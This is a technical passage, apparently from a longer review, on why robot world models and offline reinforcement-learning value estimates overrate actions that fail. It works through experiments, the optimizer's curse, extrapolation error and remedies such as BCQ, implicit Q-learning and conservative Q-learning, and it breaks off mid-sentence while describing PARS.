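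CureWM didn't improve every kind of prediction. For tilted wrists, the share of successful sequences with low values rose from 35 to 68 percent. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of the extra training, the model's optimism about them got worse in one of two test groups. But on two other sets of tasks with no altered demonstrations in training, AUROC improved from 0.522 to 0.629 and from 0.466 to 0.587. Most of the test demonstrations had also appeared, unaltered, in the original training data, and only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations entirely new to the model.

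Xu and colleagues also repaired a video model for a real robot arm that picks up and places a cup. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The model trained only on successes made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences, and the repaired model did so for 10. Human raters judged half of these sequences. They saw success in 8 of 15 predictions from the model before the repair and in none from the repaired model, while the image measure counted 13 and 6 as optimistic. The measure therefore exaggerated the optimism of both models, although the improvement was real.

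### Weak policies that look strong

A world model that turns some failures into successes helps weak policies most, because they fail more often. If it does this to a fixed share b of failures, a policy with true success rate S gets the estimate

Ŝ = S + b(1 − S)

If a world model predicts success for 30 percent of the attempts that would fail (b = 0.3), a policy that succeeds 20 percent of the time appears to succeed 44 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time appears to succeed 86 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. The stronger policy still ranks higher in this example, but the order could reverse if the model predicted success for a larger share of the weaker policy's failures than of the stronger policy's.

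Liu and colleagues compared world models' estimates of success with simulated success rates at several stages of policy training. Two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker versions of the policies. One version of a policy for turning on a stove succeeded in 42 percent of simulated trials, while the two models estimated 58 and 54 percent.

GroundedDream adds a critic, a network that learns to distinguish generated runs from recorded runs with the same starting image, instruction and actions. The recorded runs include a policy's failures as well as its successes. The world model then trains to reduce the difference between generated and recorded runs. For the stove policy, the estimate fell to 50 percent. Across all the tasks and versions of that type of policy, the correlation between estimated and simulated success rose from 0.817 to 0.959.

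In another test, Liu and colleagues moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. The policy's true success rate fell from 68 to 0 percent. The original world model's estimate fell from 60 to 36 percent, while the estimate from the version with the critic fell from 64 to 4 percent. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The original model slightly underestimated success with the bowl in its usual range and overestimated it only after the bowl was moved, when the policy failed every time.

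Some of the overestimate can come from the model that judges the videos. On 500 videos from the physics simulator, Liu and colleagues' judge labeled 24 of 224 failures as successes and 8 of 276 successes as failures. Even with a perfect world model, this judge would therefore put the success rate at 58.4 percent instead of the true 55.2 percent.

### Training on actions with no recorded outcome

CureWM needs someone to carry out every altered action. Li and colleagues avoid this in DreamTrue. They shift the end point of a recorded movement, work out the commands needed to reach the new end point, and have the world model generate a video. There is no real video to compare it with, but some mistakes are visible without one, such as an object that floats or disappears. People labelled such defects in tens of thousands of videos, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. Li and colleagues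 then trained the world model to generate videos with fewer predicted defects.

Human annotators found faulty interactions between robot and object in 48.12 percent of videos before this training and 6.25 percent after it, across 160 test cases with altered movements. The robot's movements still followed the commands about as closely as before. But the reward model scores only what the cameras show, so if the hand hides a failed grasp, a video of a successful lift can look flawless and receive a high reward.

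Li and colleagues also compared predicted and simulated success rates for four policies on three tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. DreamTrue's average error was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline. The baseline's fitted line was

estimated rate = 0.919 × true rate + 8.7 points

A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time would get an estimate of about 18 percent, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would get about 91 percent, so weak policies are again overestimated most. Each of the 24 success rates is based on an average of only ten action sequences, so one wrong outcome changes a rate by about ten points. Besides the new training, DreamTrue uses more accurate camera positions to show the model where the robot will move, so the training may explain only part of its advantage.

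### Finding the gaps in coverage

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that errors like these come mainly from gaps in the data. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and games and found that its errors were concentrated in rarely visited situations. They describe three kinds of error: misrepresenting the scene before predicting anything, ignoring the action, and drifting into impossible events over a long run, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

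They propose three warning signs that need no recorded outcome:

- The first tests whether a predicted scene survives conversion into an image and back. The model stores each scene as a list of numbers ẑ, and the measure is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. A large value suggests a scene unlike those it learned to represent.
- The second uses the fact that the model builds each frame by refining random noise in steps. It measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps.
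- The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the spread. Like agreement within an ensemble, a small spread can be misleading if every repetition shows the same false success.

Hansen and Wang divide each of the three measures by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raises all of them. On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each measure tended to rise with the model's actual error. They didn't test whether the measures identify false successes in particular.

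One way to test whether a model ignores actions is to shuffle the actions among examples and see how much the prediction error changes. The action shuffle ratio is the error with shuffled actions divided by the error with the correct ones. If the errors are 0.021 and 0.020, the ratio is 1.05, and the actions hardly affect the predictions. A high ratio doesn't show as clearly that the model is sound, because predicting the arm's movement correctly could be enough to produce one, even if the model also predicts that a cup will rise after the gripper misses it.

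One remedy is to sample the existing data more evenly. Hansen and Wang gave every task equal weight because the 20 largest tasks made up 26 percent of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 percent. This reduced all three warning signs, but reweighting can't add a combination that no one recorded. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit, as optimism was still 78.3 percent after they repeated 300 failures already in their model's training data.

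The other remedy is to collect new data on actions whose outcomes the world model is likely to predict badly. The model predicts the outcomes of several possible action sequences, and the agent carries out the one with the highest predicted error. Hansen and Wang used as few as 50 runs collected this way to adapt their model to environments it had never seen, and its performance was close to that achieved with data collected by people. They tested this in simulated environments, where a bad action does no damage.

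### Realistic failures after training on successes

Prophet is a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues report that it produced realistic failures even after fine-tuning on successful runs alone. Policies trained inside it also improved, by 5 to 17 percent on public benchmarks and 24 to 30 percent on real robots. The training method compares runs within a group, so it could not have worked if every simulated run had looked equally successful.

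Earlier training may explain part of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Prophet was trained on large datasets from different robots, which could have taught it how objects respond to a wide range of movements. But DreamDojo also had broad earlier training, and it scored low on failure preservation after further training on successes.

Prophet also receives a picture of where each gripper will be and how far it will open, which could make a missed grasp easier to detect than from motor commands alone. The pictures can't be a sufficient explanation either, because DreamTrue receives similar ones and still generated faulty interactions in almost half of its altered test cases before its extra training.

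How well a model predicts failure probably also depends on how the action fails. A gripper that closes well to the side of a cup leaves a visible gap, while a slightly weak grip looks almost the same as a firm one until the cup slips. A model could show the first failure correctly and miss the second. A model can also produce some realistic failures and still miss many others, so Prophet's examples don't establish how often it is right about failing actions. Even for a single model, the rate of optimism can depend on which output is tested. On 231 failing sequences, Xu and colleagues' model before repair was optimistic in 72.7 percent of its values but only 55.8 percent of its generated images.

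### Has better prediction led to better control?

The best evidence that it can comes from Liu and colleagues. They started with a policy trained on a few demonstrations for each of four real-robot tasks, then trained it further inside either the original world model or the version with the critic. Both world models learned from the same recorded runs. Each policy then made 200 attempts on the real robot.

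| Policy | Successes in 200 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62 | 31% |
| Further training in the original world model | 78 | 39% |
| Further training in the world model with the critic | 102 | 51% |

The difference between the last two is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). In simulation, the version with the critic also produced better policies in all six comparisons across two tasks and three random seeds. When Liu and colleagues replayed imagined actions from one task in the physics simulator, the rewards from the version with the critic matched the true outcomes more often, which would make training less likely to reinforce failing actions. The critic also improved image quality and the predicted positions of objects, so reduced optimism may not account for the whole gain.

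Xu and colleagues did not find a similar benefit. Average success on their four main sets of tasks was 96.55 percent after CureWM and 96.80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Using the improved values to choose among several candidate actions also gave no clear benefit. On another set of tasks, extra training on altered grasping demonstrations made the predicted values more sensitive to changes in the action, but success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised it to 26.

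The design of Cosmos Policy explains part of this drop in success. The same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so training on a failed sequence also teaches it to copy the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues removed the action-copying term from the training loss for failed sequences, success rose from 17 to 20 of 30 on the drawer task and from 23 to 30 of 30 on closing a double door. The values became less sensitive to the action, though the gap was still larger than in the original model. GroundedDream uses separate networks for the policy and the world model and keeps the world model fixed while the policy trains, so the world model can learn from failures without teaching the policy to repeat them.

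## What happens when a rule picks the action with the highest estimate?

Robot world models often err in one direction, predicting success for actions that fail. But a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate can choose badly even when a model's estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the rule picks it in either case.

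### Unbiased estimates, biased choices

Suppose a doctor can give a patient any of ten treatments. The standard treatment is worth 1, and so many similar patients have received it that the model's estimate is exactly right. The other nine are worth 0, and no similar patient has received them. The model's estimates for these nine have independent random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the ten estimates is biased, meaning too high or too low on average.

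The greedy rule picks the standard treatment only if the other nine estimates are all below 1. Each has a probability of about 0.841 of being below 1, so the probability that the rule picks an unsupported treatment is

1 − 0.841⁹ ≈ 0.79

The chosen treatment's estimate averages about 1.55, but its true value averages only 0.21. Giving everyone the standard treatment would yield 1.

The bias doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let Q̂(a) be the estimate for action a. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any given action, so the same is true of their averages:

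E[maxₐ Q̂(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q̂(a)]

The two sides are equal only if the same action always has the highest estimate. Underestimates don't cancel out overestimates, because the rule rarely picks an action whose estimate is too low.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an organisation might rank projects by their expected profit. Smith and Winkler show that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short by 0.85 on average. Choosing it does no harm, because the other two options are no better. In the treatment example,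 the wrong choice makes the outcome worse by an average of 0.79 per patient.

The size of the effect depends on the options. A simulation error affected some of the figures in the original paper, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirms that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move farther apart. The treatment example behaves in the same way, and it is also sensitive to other assumptions:

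| Change to the example | Chance of picking an unsupported treatment |
|---|---|
| No change | 79% |
| 24 unsupported treatments instead of 9 | 98% |
| Errors half as large | 19% |
| Standard treatment worth 3 instead of 1 | 1% |
| Standard treatment's estimate has the same size of error as the others | 66% |
| All nine unsupported treatments share a single error | 16% |

The sepsis records have 25 possible actions in each state, so 24 unsupported alternatives is realistic for a state in which doctors almost always do the same thing. A network's errors are probably neither independent nor identical, because the same parameters produce all its estimates.

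### How an overestimate spreads backwards

In a sequence of decisions, the maximum also affects how the model learns. Q-learning, a standard way to estimate action values, uses records that each contain a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It trains Q(s,a) towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

This is bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate on a target that contains another value estimate. It lets a method learn about a new policy from records of an old one, because the record supplies one step and the model estimates what the new policy would earn afterwards. But the maximum covers every action possible in s′, including actions no one took there. *SMAC* (2026) points out that an overestimate for one of these actions makes the target too high, which can lead the policy to choose more bad actions of the same kind.

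Suppose a patient passes through states A, B and C, with no reward until the treatment at C. The standard treatment at C is worth 1. An untried treatment is worth 0, but the model estimates it at 1.7. With γ = 0.99, this error raises the target for the treatment leading from B to C from 0.99 to 1.68, and the target for the one leading from A to B from 0.98 to 1.67. Even thousands of records of the treatments at A and B would not correct these targets, because the error comes from the estimate at C. If another treatment at A were worth 1.2, the rule would reject it, send the patient through B to C, and give the untried treatment there, for a total reward of 0.

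Errors can also build up along the way. Suppose picking the maximum makes every target too high by 0.5, in addition to any excess already in the next state's estimate. In the long run, the total excess e satisfies

e = 0.5 + γe, so e = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the estimate exceeds the true value by 4.8 after ten steps, 32 after a hundred, and 50 in the limit. If the true reward averages 0.2 per step, the true value is 20 and the estimate eventually reaches 70. With γ = 0.9, the excess would reach only 5, so the problem is worse when later rewards count for more.

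*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls the error in these estimates extrapolation error. One source is actions missing from the dataset. Another is having too few records to show how often an action leads to each possible next state. A third is that the dataset may contain few of the situations the new policy would often meet, so those situations count for little in training.

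They also prove that, under standard conditions, Q-learning on a fixed dataset with a table of values instead of a network finds the right values for a different problem. In that problem, taking an action that is missing from the data ends the run and gives a reward equal to that action's starting value in the table. The greedy rule therefore avoids missing actions if the starting values are zero and all rewards are positive, but picks them if the starting values are very high. The error can be large, but it stays finite because training never changes the entries for missing actions.

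### When raising an estimate also raises its target

A network doesn't store a separate estimate for each action, so training it on one action also changes its estimates for others. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* how this can make estimates grow without limit, a process they call self-excitation.

Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state combined with the action that has the highest estimate there. Training moves the estimate f(x) towards its target, r + γf(x*). The same update also changes f(x*), by an amount that depends on the neural tangent kernel k(x*, x). After a small training step of size η, the gap between the estimate and its target is multiplied by

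1 + η[γk(x*, x) − k(x, x)]

If γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x), each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate. The gap between them widens, which makes the next update larger.

This can happen in a model with a single weight. Let f(x) = wx, with x = 1, x* = 2, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. The estimate is w and its target is 1 + 1.98w. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies the gap between the estimate and the target by 1.098. After 100 updates the estimate is above 11,000, although rewards of at most 1 cannot total more than 100 at this discount. The estimate and target would agree at w ≈ −1.02, but training moves w away from that value. If x* were 0.5, each update would shrink the gap by about 5 percent and w would settle at 1.98.

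With a whole dataset, the gaps affect one another, and a matrix replaces the single factor:

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Here X lists the recorded states and actions, X* lists the next states with their highest-estimate actions, and G contains the kernel values for every pair. Yue and colleagues prove that the gaps grow without limit if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning that some pattern of errors grows with every update. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 of training to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network broke down at that step. Growth is slower with Adam, a more common training method. The estimates of a three-layer network grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the training time made them about eight times larger.

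This loop requires k(x*, x) to be large even when x* is far from the data. It is often large in ordinary ReLU networks because they extrapolate linearly far from the data. In a small network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that a change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4).

The theory assumes that the highest-estimate actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values stabilize during training. Both stabilized in the experiments, but Yue and colleagues can't fully explain why. Their analysis also leaves out a common safeguard, which computes targets from a slowly changing copy of the network. That copy delays the feedback, so divergence in practice may take longer than the theory predicts.

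### Why the highest estimates lie at the edge

Yue and colleagues noticed that as estimates diverged, the actions with the highest estimates moved to the border of the allowed range. This can happen even without the feedback loop. The 2025 paper *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* tests networks whose training targets used the next recorded action instead of the action with the highest estimate.

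*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) then finds the action with the highest estimate in each state. An action here is a list of numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints, and its norm measures how far it is from zero. The table gives the average norm of these highest-estimate actions as a share of the largest possible norm.

| Task | Recorded actions | Highest-estimate actions | Highest-estimate actions with layer normalisation |
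|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The paper concludes that these actions almost always lie outside the convex hull of the actions recorded for that state, at the limit of what the robot can do. An average norm can't prove this for every state, since some recorded actions may also have been extreme. But linear extrapolation would produce this pattern. If the estimated benefit of a drug rises in a straight line beyond the recorded doses, the highest estimate is at the maximum allowed dose, however small the slope. With several drugs or joints, this can happen separately for each one.

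Layer normalisation hardly changed the result. It limits how high an estimate can go, but the highest estimate can still be at the edge.

Extreme actions aren't always wrong, since full force may be the best choice for some movements. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence about their quality by comparing several ways of adjusting a policy's actions to increase their estimated value. One method, which follows the slope of the estimate at points outside the data, produced the highest estimates and the actions farthest from any in the dataset, but it performed poorly.

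### Three datasets for a hopping robot

In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much these errors could harm a policy. They trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. Their learning method, DDPG, trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each experiment, an "offline" agent used DDPG to learn from another agent's records without controlling the robot during training.

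| Dataset | Where the data came from | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All one million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | Performed much worse than the other agent, with very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | An agent training at the same time for one million steps, with less noise | Performed much worse in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
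| Imitation | One million steps by a fully trained agent | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

The imitation dataset contained little information about what happens after bad actions. Copying its actions would have worked, but the offline agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because their estimates were too high.

The concurrent experiment rules out several other explanations. Both agents used the same method and learned from the same records. The active agent, which controlled the robot, learned well and had stable value estimates, so the data and method were good enough for that agent. The agents differed in their starting parameters, and only the active agent chose actions. When it overestimated an action, it tried the action and recorded the result. The offline agent overestimated different actions, which the data might never include.

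### What later experiments changed

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. An active agent played each game, and a passive agent with different starting parameters trained on the same examples in the same order. The passive agents generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of game states on average, although their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took.

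Bootstrapping was not the main cause. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the same training targets as the active one, so that its overestimates could not enter its targets. It stopped overestimating, but it still failed to learn to play well in all but the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained agent and continued to train only the copy, using data from the original. The copy's performance quickly collapsed in most games. It also collapsed when they trained the copy without bootstrapping, to predict the total rewards that followed each action. Its predictions were accurate for the usual actions but often wrong for rare ones, and some of those errors were large enough to change which action it chose.

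They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the main cause is that networks extrapolate poorly to actions with little data. This fits the treatment example, where the rule makes only one decision and still picks an unsupported treatment 79 percent of the time. The passive agent got worse when it trained for longer on the same data. It did better when the active agent took more random actions, which added more examples of unusual choices to the data.

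Fujimoto and colleagues' result came from a standard method with no protection against unsupported actions. Their paper also introduced BCQ, which mostly limits the choice to actions like those in the data, and many other remedies followed. By 2023, according to Yue and colleagues, the best offline methods averaged more than 90 on a standard set of tasks that includes Hopper, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. But when they kept only 1 percent of the records, popular methods scored about 50 to 150 points in total across nine tasks. Value estimates also diverged, even in methods designed to prevent this.

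Much larger datasets haven't solved the problem for long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to one billion steps of simulated robot data, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They chose tasks and data that avoided large gaps in coverage. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving several cubes. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them.

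To find out why, Park and colleagues built a simpler task that works like a combination lock. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions evenly in every state, so no action was unsupported. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which uses an estimate after every step, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate.

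Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's estimates were much farther from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the task. A small error at each step can explain this. If every target is too high by 0.01 and there is no discounting, 4,096 steps add up to an error of about 41, while 64 jumps of 64 steps each add up to 0.64. Each estimate would differ from its target by only 0.01 in both cases, so a low training error doesn't show that the values are right. Larger networks and slower training helped little.

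The problem still concerns researchers in 2026. *SMAC* describes errors in value estimates as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *RankQ* (2026) warns that overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions can hinder policy training or make it crash.

### Why a good model class is not enough

Choosing the right form of model does not always solve the problem. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that when decisions come in long sequences, extrapolating correctly can require an impossible amount of data, even if the true values are a weighted sum of known features.

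They make two generous assumptions. The value of every action under every policy is an exact weighted sum of d known features, and the data cover all d directions in the space of features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, the number of records needed then grows only in proportion to d. For H decisions in a row, any method needs at least on the order of

(d/2)^H

records in the worst case, just to estimate the value of one given policy to within a fixed margin with 90 percent confidence. With 20 features and 20 decisions, that is 10²⁰ records.

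The proof uses a problem in which each step has d/2 ordinary states and one special state. The data include actions taken in the ordinary states, some of which lead to the special state, but none taken in the special state itself. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so the weighted sum still determines its value. But that value is √(d/2) times the value of an action in an ordinary state, so any error in the ordinary value grows by the same factor.

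At the previous step, the value of an ordinary state depends on the special state that follows it, so the larger error carries over and grows again. With 20 features, the error grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, at each step, and by 10¹⁰ over 20 steps. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting this growth takes 10²⁰ times as many records.

The problem arises even though the policy is fixed in advance and the method never picks a maximum, because the method has to use values for states where the data contain no actions. Real problems may be much easier than this worst case. Wang and colleagues show that far fewer records are enough if the new policy leads to situations similar to those in the data, or if the features meet a stronger condition that keeps every step of the calculation within the model. If it is also possible to try the policy,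 the number of records needed to find a good one under the original assumptions grows only as a power of the number of features and steps, not exponentially.

### Why trying an action can correct the estimate

In the treatment example, suppose the doctor can see the result of each treatment and update the model. When the rule picks an unsupported treatment, the result is 0, and the estimate for that treatment falls to 0. The rule then picks the treatment with the next-highest estimate, and continues until the standard treatment has the highest one. On average, 1.4 of the nine unsupported treatments start with an estimate above 1 (9 × 0.159), so the rule makes about 1.4 bad choices in total. Without updates, the rule makes an average of 789 bad choices over 1,000 similar patients.

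This assumes that a single trial reveals a treatment's value and that updating one estimate leaves the others unchanged. Noisy results would require more trials. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difference between online and offline learning. An online agent tries the actions it overestimates, and the resulting data correct its estimates. An offline agent gets no such data, and bootstrapping can make its overestimates grow. Even online, lock-in can leave underestimates uncorrected.

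Even a limited amount of new data can help. Ostrovski and colleagues let their passive agent play the games and added that experience to its training data. When this experience made up 10 to 20 percent of the data, the gap between the passive and active agents became much smaller, and at 50 percent it disappeared. The added experience included the actions that the passive agent overestimated. More training on the active agent's data alone had made the passive agent worse, so the total amount of training does not explain the improvement.

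The correction isn't immediate. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave the value network a much longer description of each state and action, and found extrapolation error in agents learning online. On a simulated four-legged robot, value estimates sometimes jumped as performance dropped sharply. The agents recovered as new results came in, and their performance rose over the whole run.

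## What can a decision rule do about it, and at what cost?

To stop a rule from picking overestimated actions, designers can exclude unfamiliar actions, lower their estimates, pass the decision to a person, or collect the missing data. The downside of each remedy depends largely on whether people already took the best actions.

### Considering only familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) for the kind of fixed dataset on which their hopping robots failed. BCQ trains a generative model, a network that produces actions like those recorded in similar states. In state s, this model proposes n actions a₁, …, aₙ. A second network adjusts each proposal by an amount ξᵢ between −Φ and Φ, and the rule takes the adjusted action with the highest value of

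Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ)

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ copies past behaviour. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. In the example with ten treatments, similar patients had received only the standard one, so a good generative model would propose only that treatment. The rule would then earn 1 per patient instead of 0.21.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version of the method that stores values in a table learns a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, so one record is enough to show that result. Patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment, so a single lucky recovery could make a bad treatment look good.

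In every experiment on simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had produced the data. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Simply copying the expert's actions did best on clean expert data.

BCQ depends on how well its generative model captures past behaviour. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that this behaviour can be hard to model when the data come from several sources. If the model generates an action that nobody took, the value network has to extrapolate again.

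Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by evaluating only recorded actions during training. Q-learning needs the value of the best action in the next state, but averaging over the recorded actions gives only the value of past behaviour. Implicit Q-learning therefore fits a state value V(s) that leans towards the better recorded actions. For each record it computes u = Q(s,a) − V(s), and it minimises the average of

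|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V(s) gets nine times the weight of one that is worse. Suppose 90 percent of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and 10 percent are worth 10. Then V(s) is 1 for τ = 0.5, 5 for τ = 0.9 and 9.2 for τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

The action values are then trained towards r + γV(s′), averaged over the next states in the data, so one lucky outcome doesn't make an action look good. Finally, a policy network learns to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). A larger β favours the better actions more strongly.

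The method can't find a better action that nobody took. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* describes a case where the recorded actions form two separate groups and the best action lies between them. If doctors gave either one or three units of a drug and two would work best, a policy that reproduces the recorded doses would almost never give two.

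### A budget for departures

Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, let the rule consider any action but limit how many times it can depart from past behaviour in one run. Their value estimates include the number of departures left, b. The value of the next state is the larger of two quantities:

- maxₐ′ Q(s′, b − 1, a′), the value of departing now, with one fewer departure left afterwards
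- the average of Q(s′, b, a′) over the behaviour policy's actions, which is the value of acting as usual and saving the budget

When b = 0, only the second option is available. The rule makes the same comparison when it acts, and it returns to past behaviour when the budget is used up or a departure has no expected gain. The limit always holds in use, whereas a penalty during training only discourages departures.

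The argument for a budget is strongest in long tasks. Liu and colleagues note that if a policy differs slightly from past behaviour at each of H steps, the difference can grow like (1 + δ)^H, where δ measures the difference at one step. With δ = 0.01, this factor is about 1.1 after ten steps and 21,000 after 1,000.

With just one departure per run, the method performed about as well as implicit Q-learning on simulated walking and running tasks of up to 1,000 steps. With ten, it beat most earlier methods. The timing of departures matters, because performance dropped when the rule used its allowed departures at randomly chosen steps.

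However, the budget counts all departures equally, however dangerous they are, and one bad drug dose can be fatal. The rule also departs where the estimated gain is largest, which may be where the estimate is most wrong. In the example with ten treatments, each patient involves only one decision, so a budget of one departure would not restrict the rule.

### Lowering the estimates

Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of an action in proportion to how poorly the data support it. Let L(a) be a lowered estimate that is never above the true value Q(a). If the rule picks the action â with the highest L, and a* is the best action, then Q(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*), so

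Q(a*) − Q(â) ≤ Q(a*) − L(a*)

The loss is at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lowered estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guarantee for a rule using unadjusted estimates depends on the largest error for any action. In the treatment example, subtracting 2 from the nine unsupported estimates would cut the chance of picking one of them from 79 percent to about 1 percent.

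Penalizing untried actions can lead to worse decisions when an untried action is better. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and an untried one is worth 2. The model estimates both correctly, but a penalty of 1.5 lowers the untried action's estimate to 0.5. The rule therefore selects the familiar action and loses 1 at every decision. Because nobody tries the alternative, no new data reveal the mistake.

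If the untried action were worth 0 and the model had estimated it at 2, the same penalty would improve the outcome by 1 per decision. The rule can't distinguish these cases. For a single decision, the penalty improves the average outcome only if fewer than half of such high estimates are correct.

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the loss that trains the value network:

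α · (average Q over penalised actions − average Q over recorded actions)

The usual version of the penalty most strongly lowers the estimates for actions with high estimated values, which a greedy rule would be most likely to pick. If the penalty's weight, α, is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value. This holds for the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for one common action can still be too high. An earlier form of the penalty left out the recorded actions and, according to Levine and colleagues, lowered the estimates too much.

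When the value estimates are stored in a table, the penalty lowers an action's estimate by α(m/p − 1), where p is the action's share of the records in that state and m is its weight in the penalty. If two actions make up 99 and 1 percent of the records, with m = 0.5 for both and α = 0.02, the rare action's estimate falls by 0.98 and the common one's rises by 0.01. Because the penalty depends on the share of records and not their number, the rare action's estimate would fall just as far with 100,000 records, where 1 percent is 1,000 patients, enough to estimate its value well. To avoid underrating such actions, the analyst has to reduce α as the dataset grows, which the theory allows.

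CQL was a large improvement in 2020. When Kumar and colleagues trained agents on 1 percent of the data from the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored about 14,000 and the best earlier method scored 384. But CQL's penalty favours recorded actions whether they are good or bad, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance dropped as the share of random actions in the data rose.

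Other methods measure uncertainty directly. They train an ensemble of world models and subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̂(s,a) − λU(s,a)

where U is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, which models with the same design may not do. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested several values of λ while keeping the rest of their method fixed. They scaled U so that its average over the dataset was 1.

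| Penalty strength λ | Average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

These averages combine very different results. On one dataset for the hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but heavy penalties made results worse on six of eight datasets with poor-quality behaviour.

Ni and colleagues' own method stops an imagined run when the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds the highest level in the dataset, and uses no penalty. Many runs last hundreds of steps, so the target depends mostly on predicted rewards and little on the value estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 in that estimate adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps but only 0.8 after 256.

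The average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 when runs stopped earlier, at a level of uncertainty that 10 percent of the dataset exceeded. The shorter runs relied more on the value estimates, which then became far too high.

### Bending the curve down at the edge

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions* addresses the straight-line extrapolation that often puts the highest estimate at the edge of the allowed range. Its method, PARS, picks actions far outside what the robot can do, such as a force 100 or 1,000 times the limit, and trains their estimates towards the lowest possible value:

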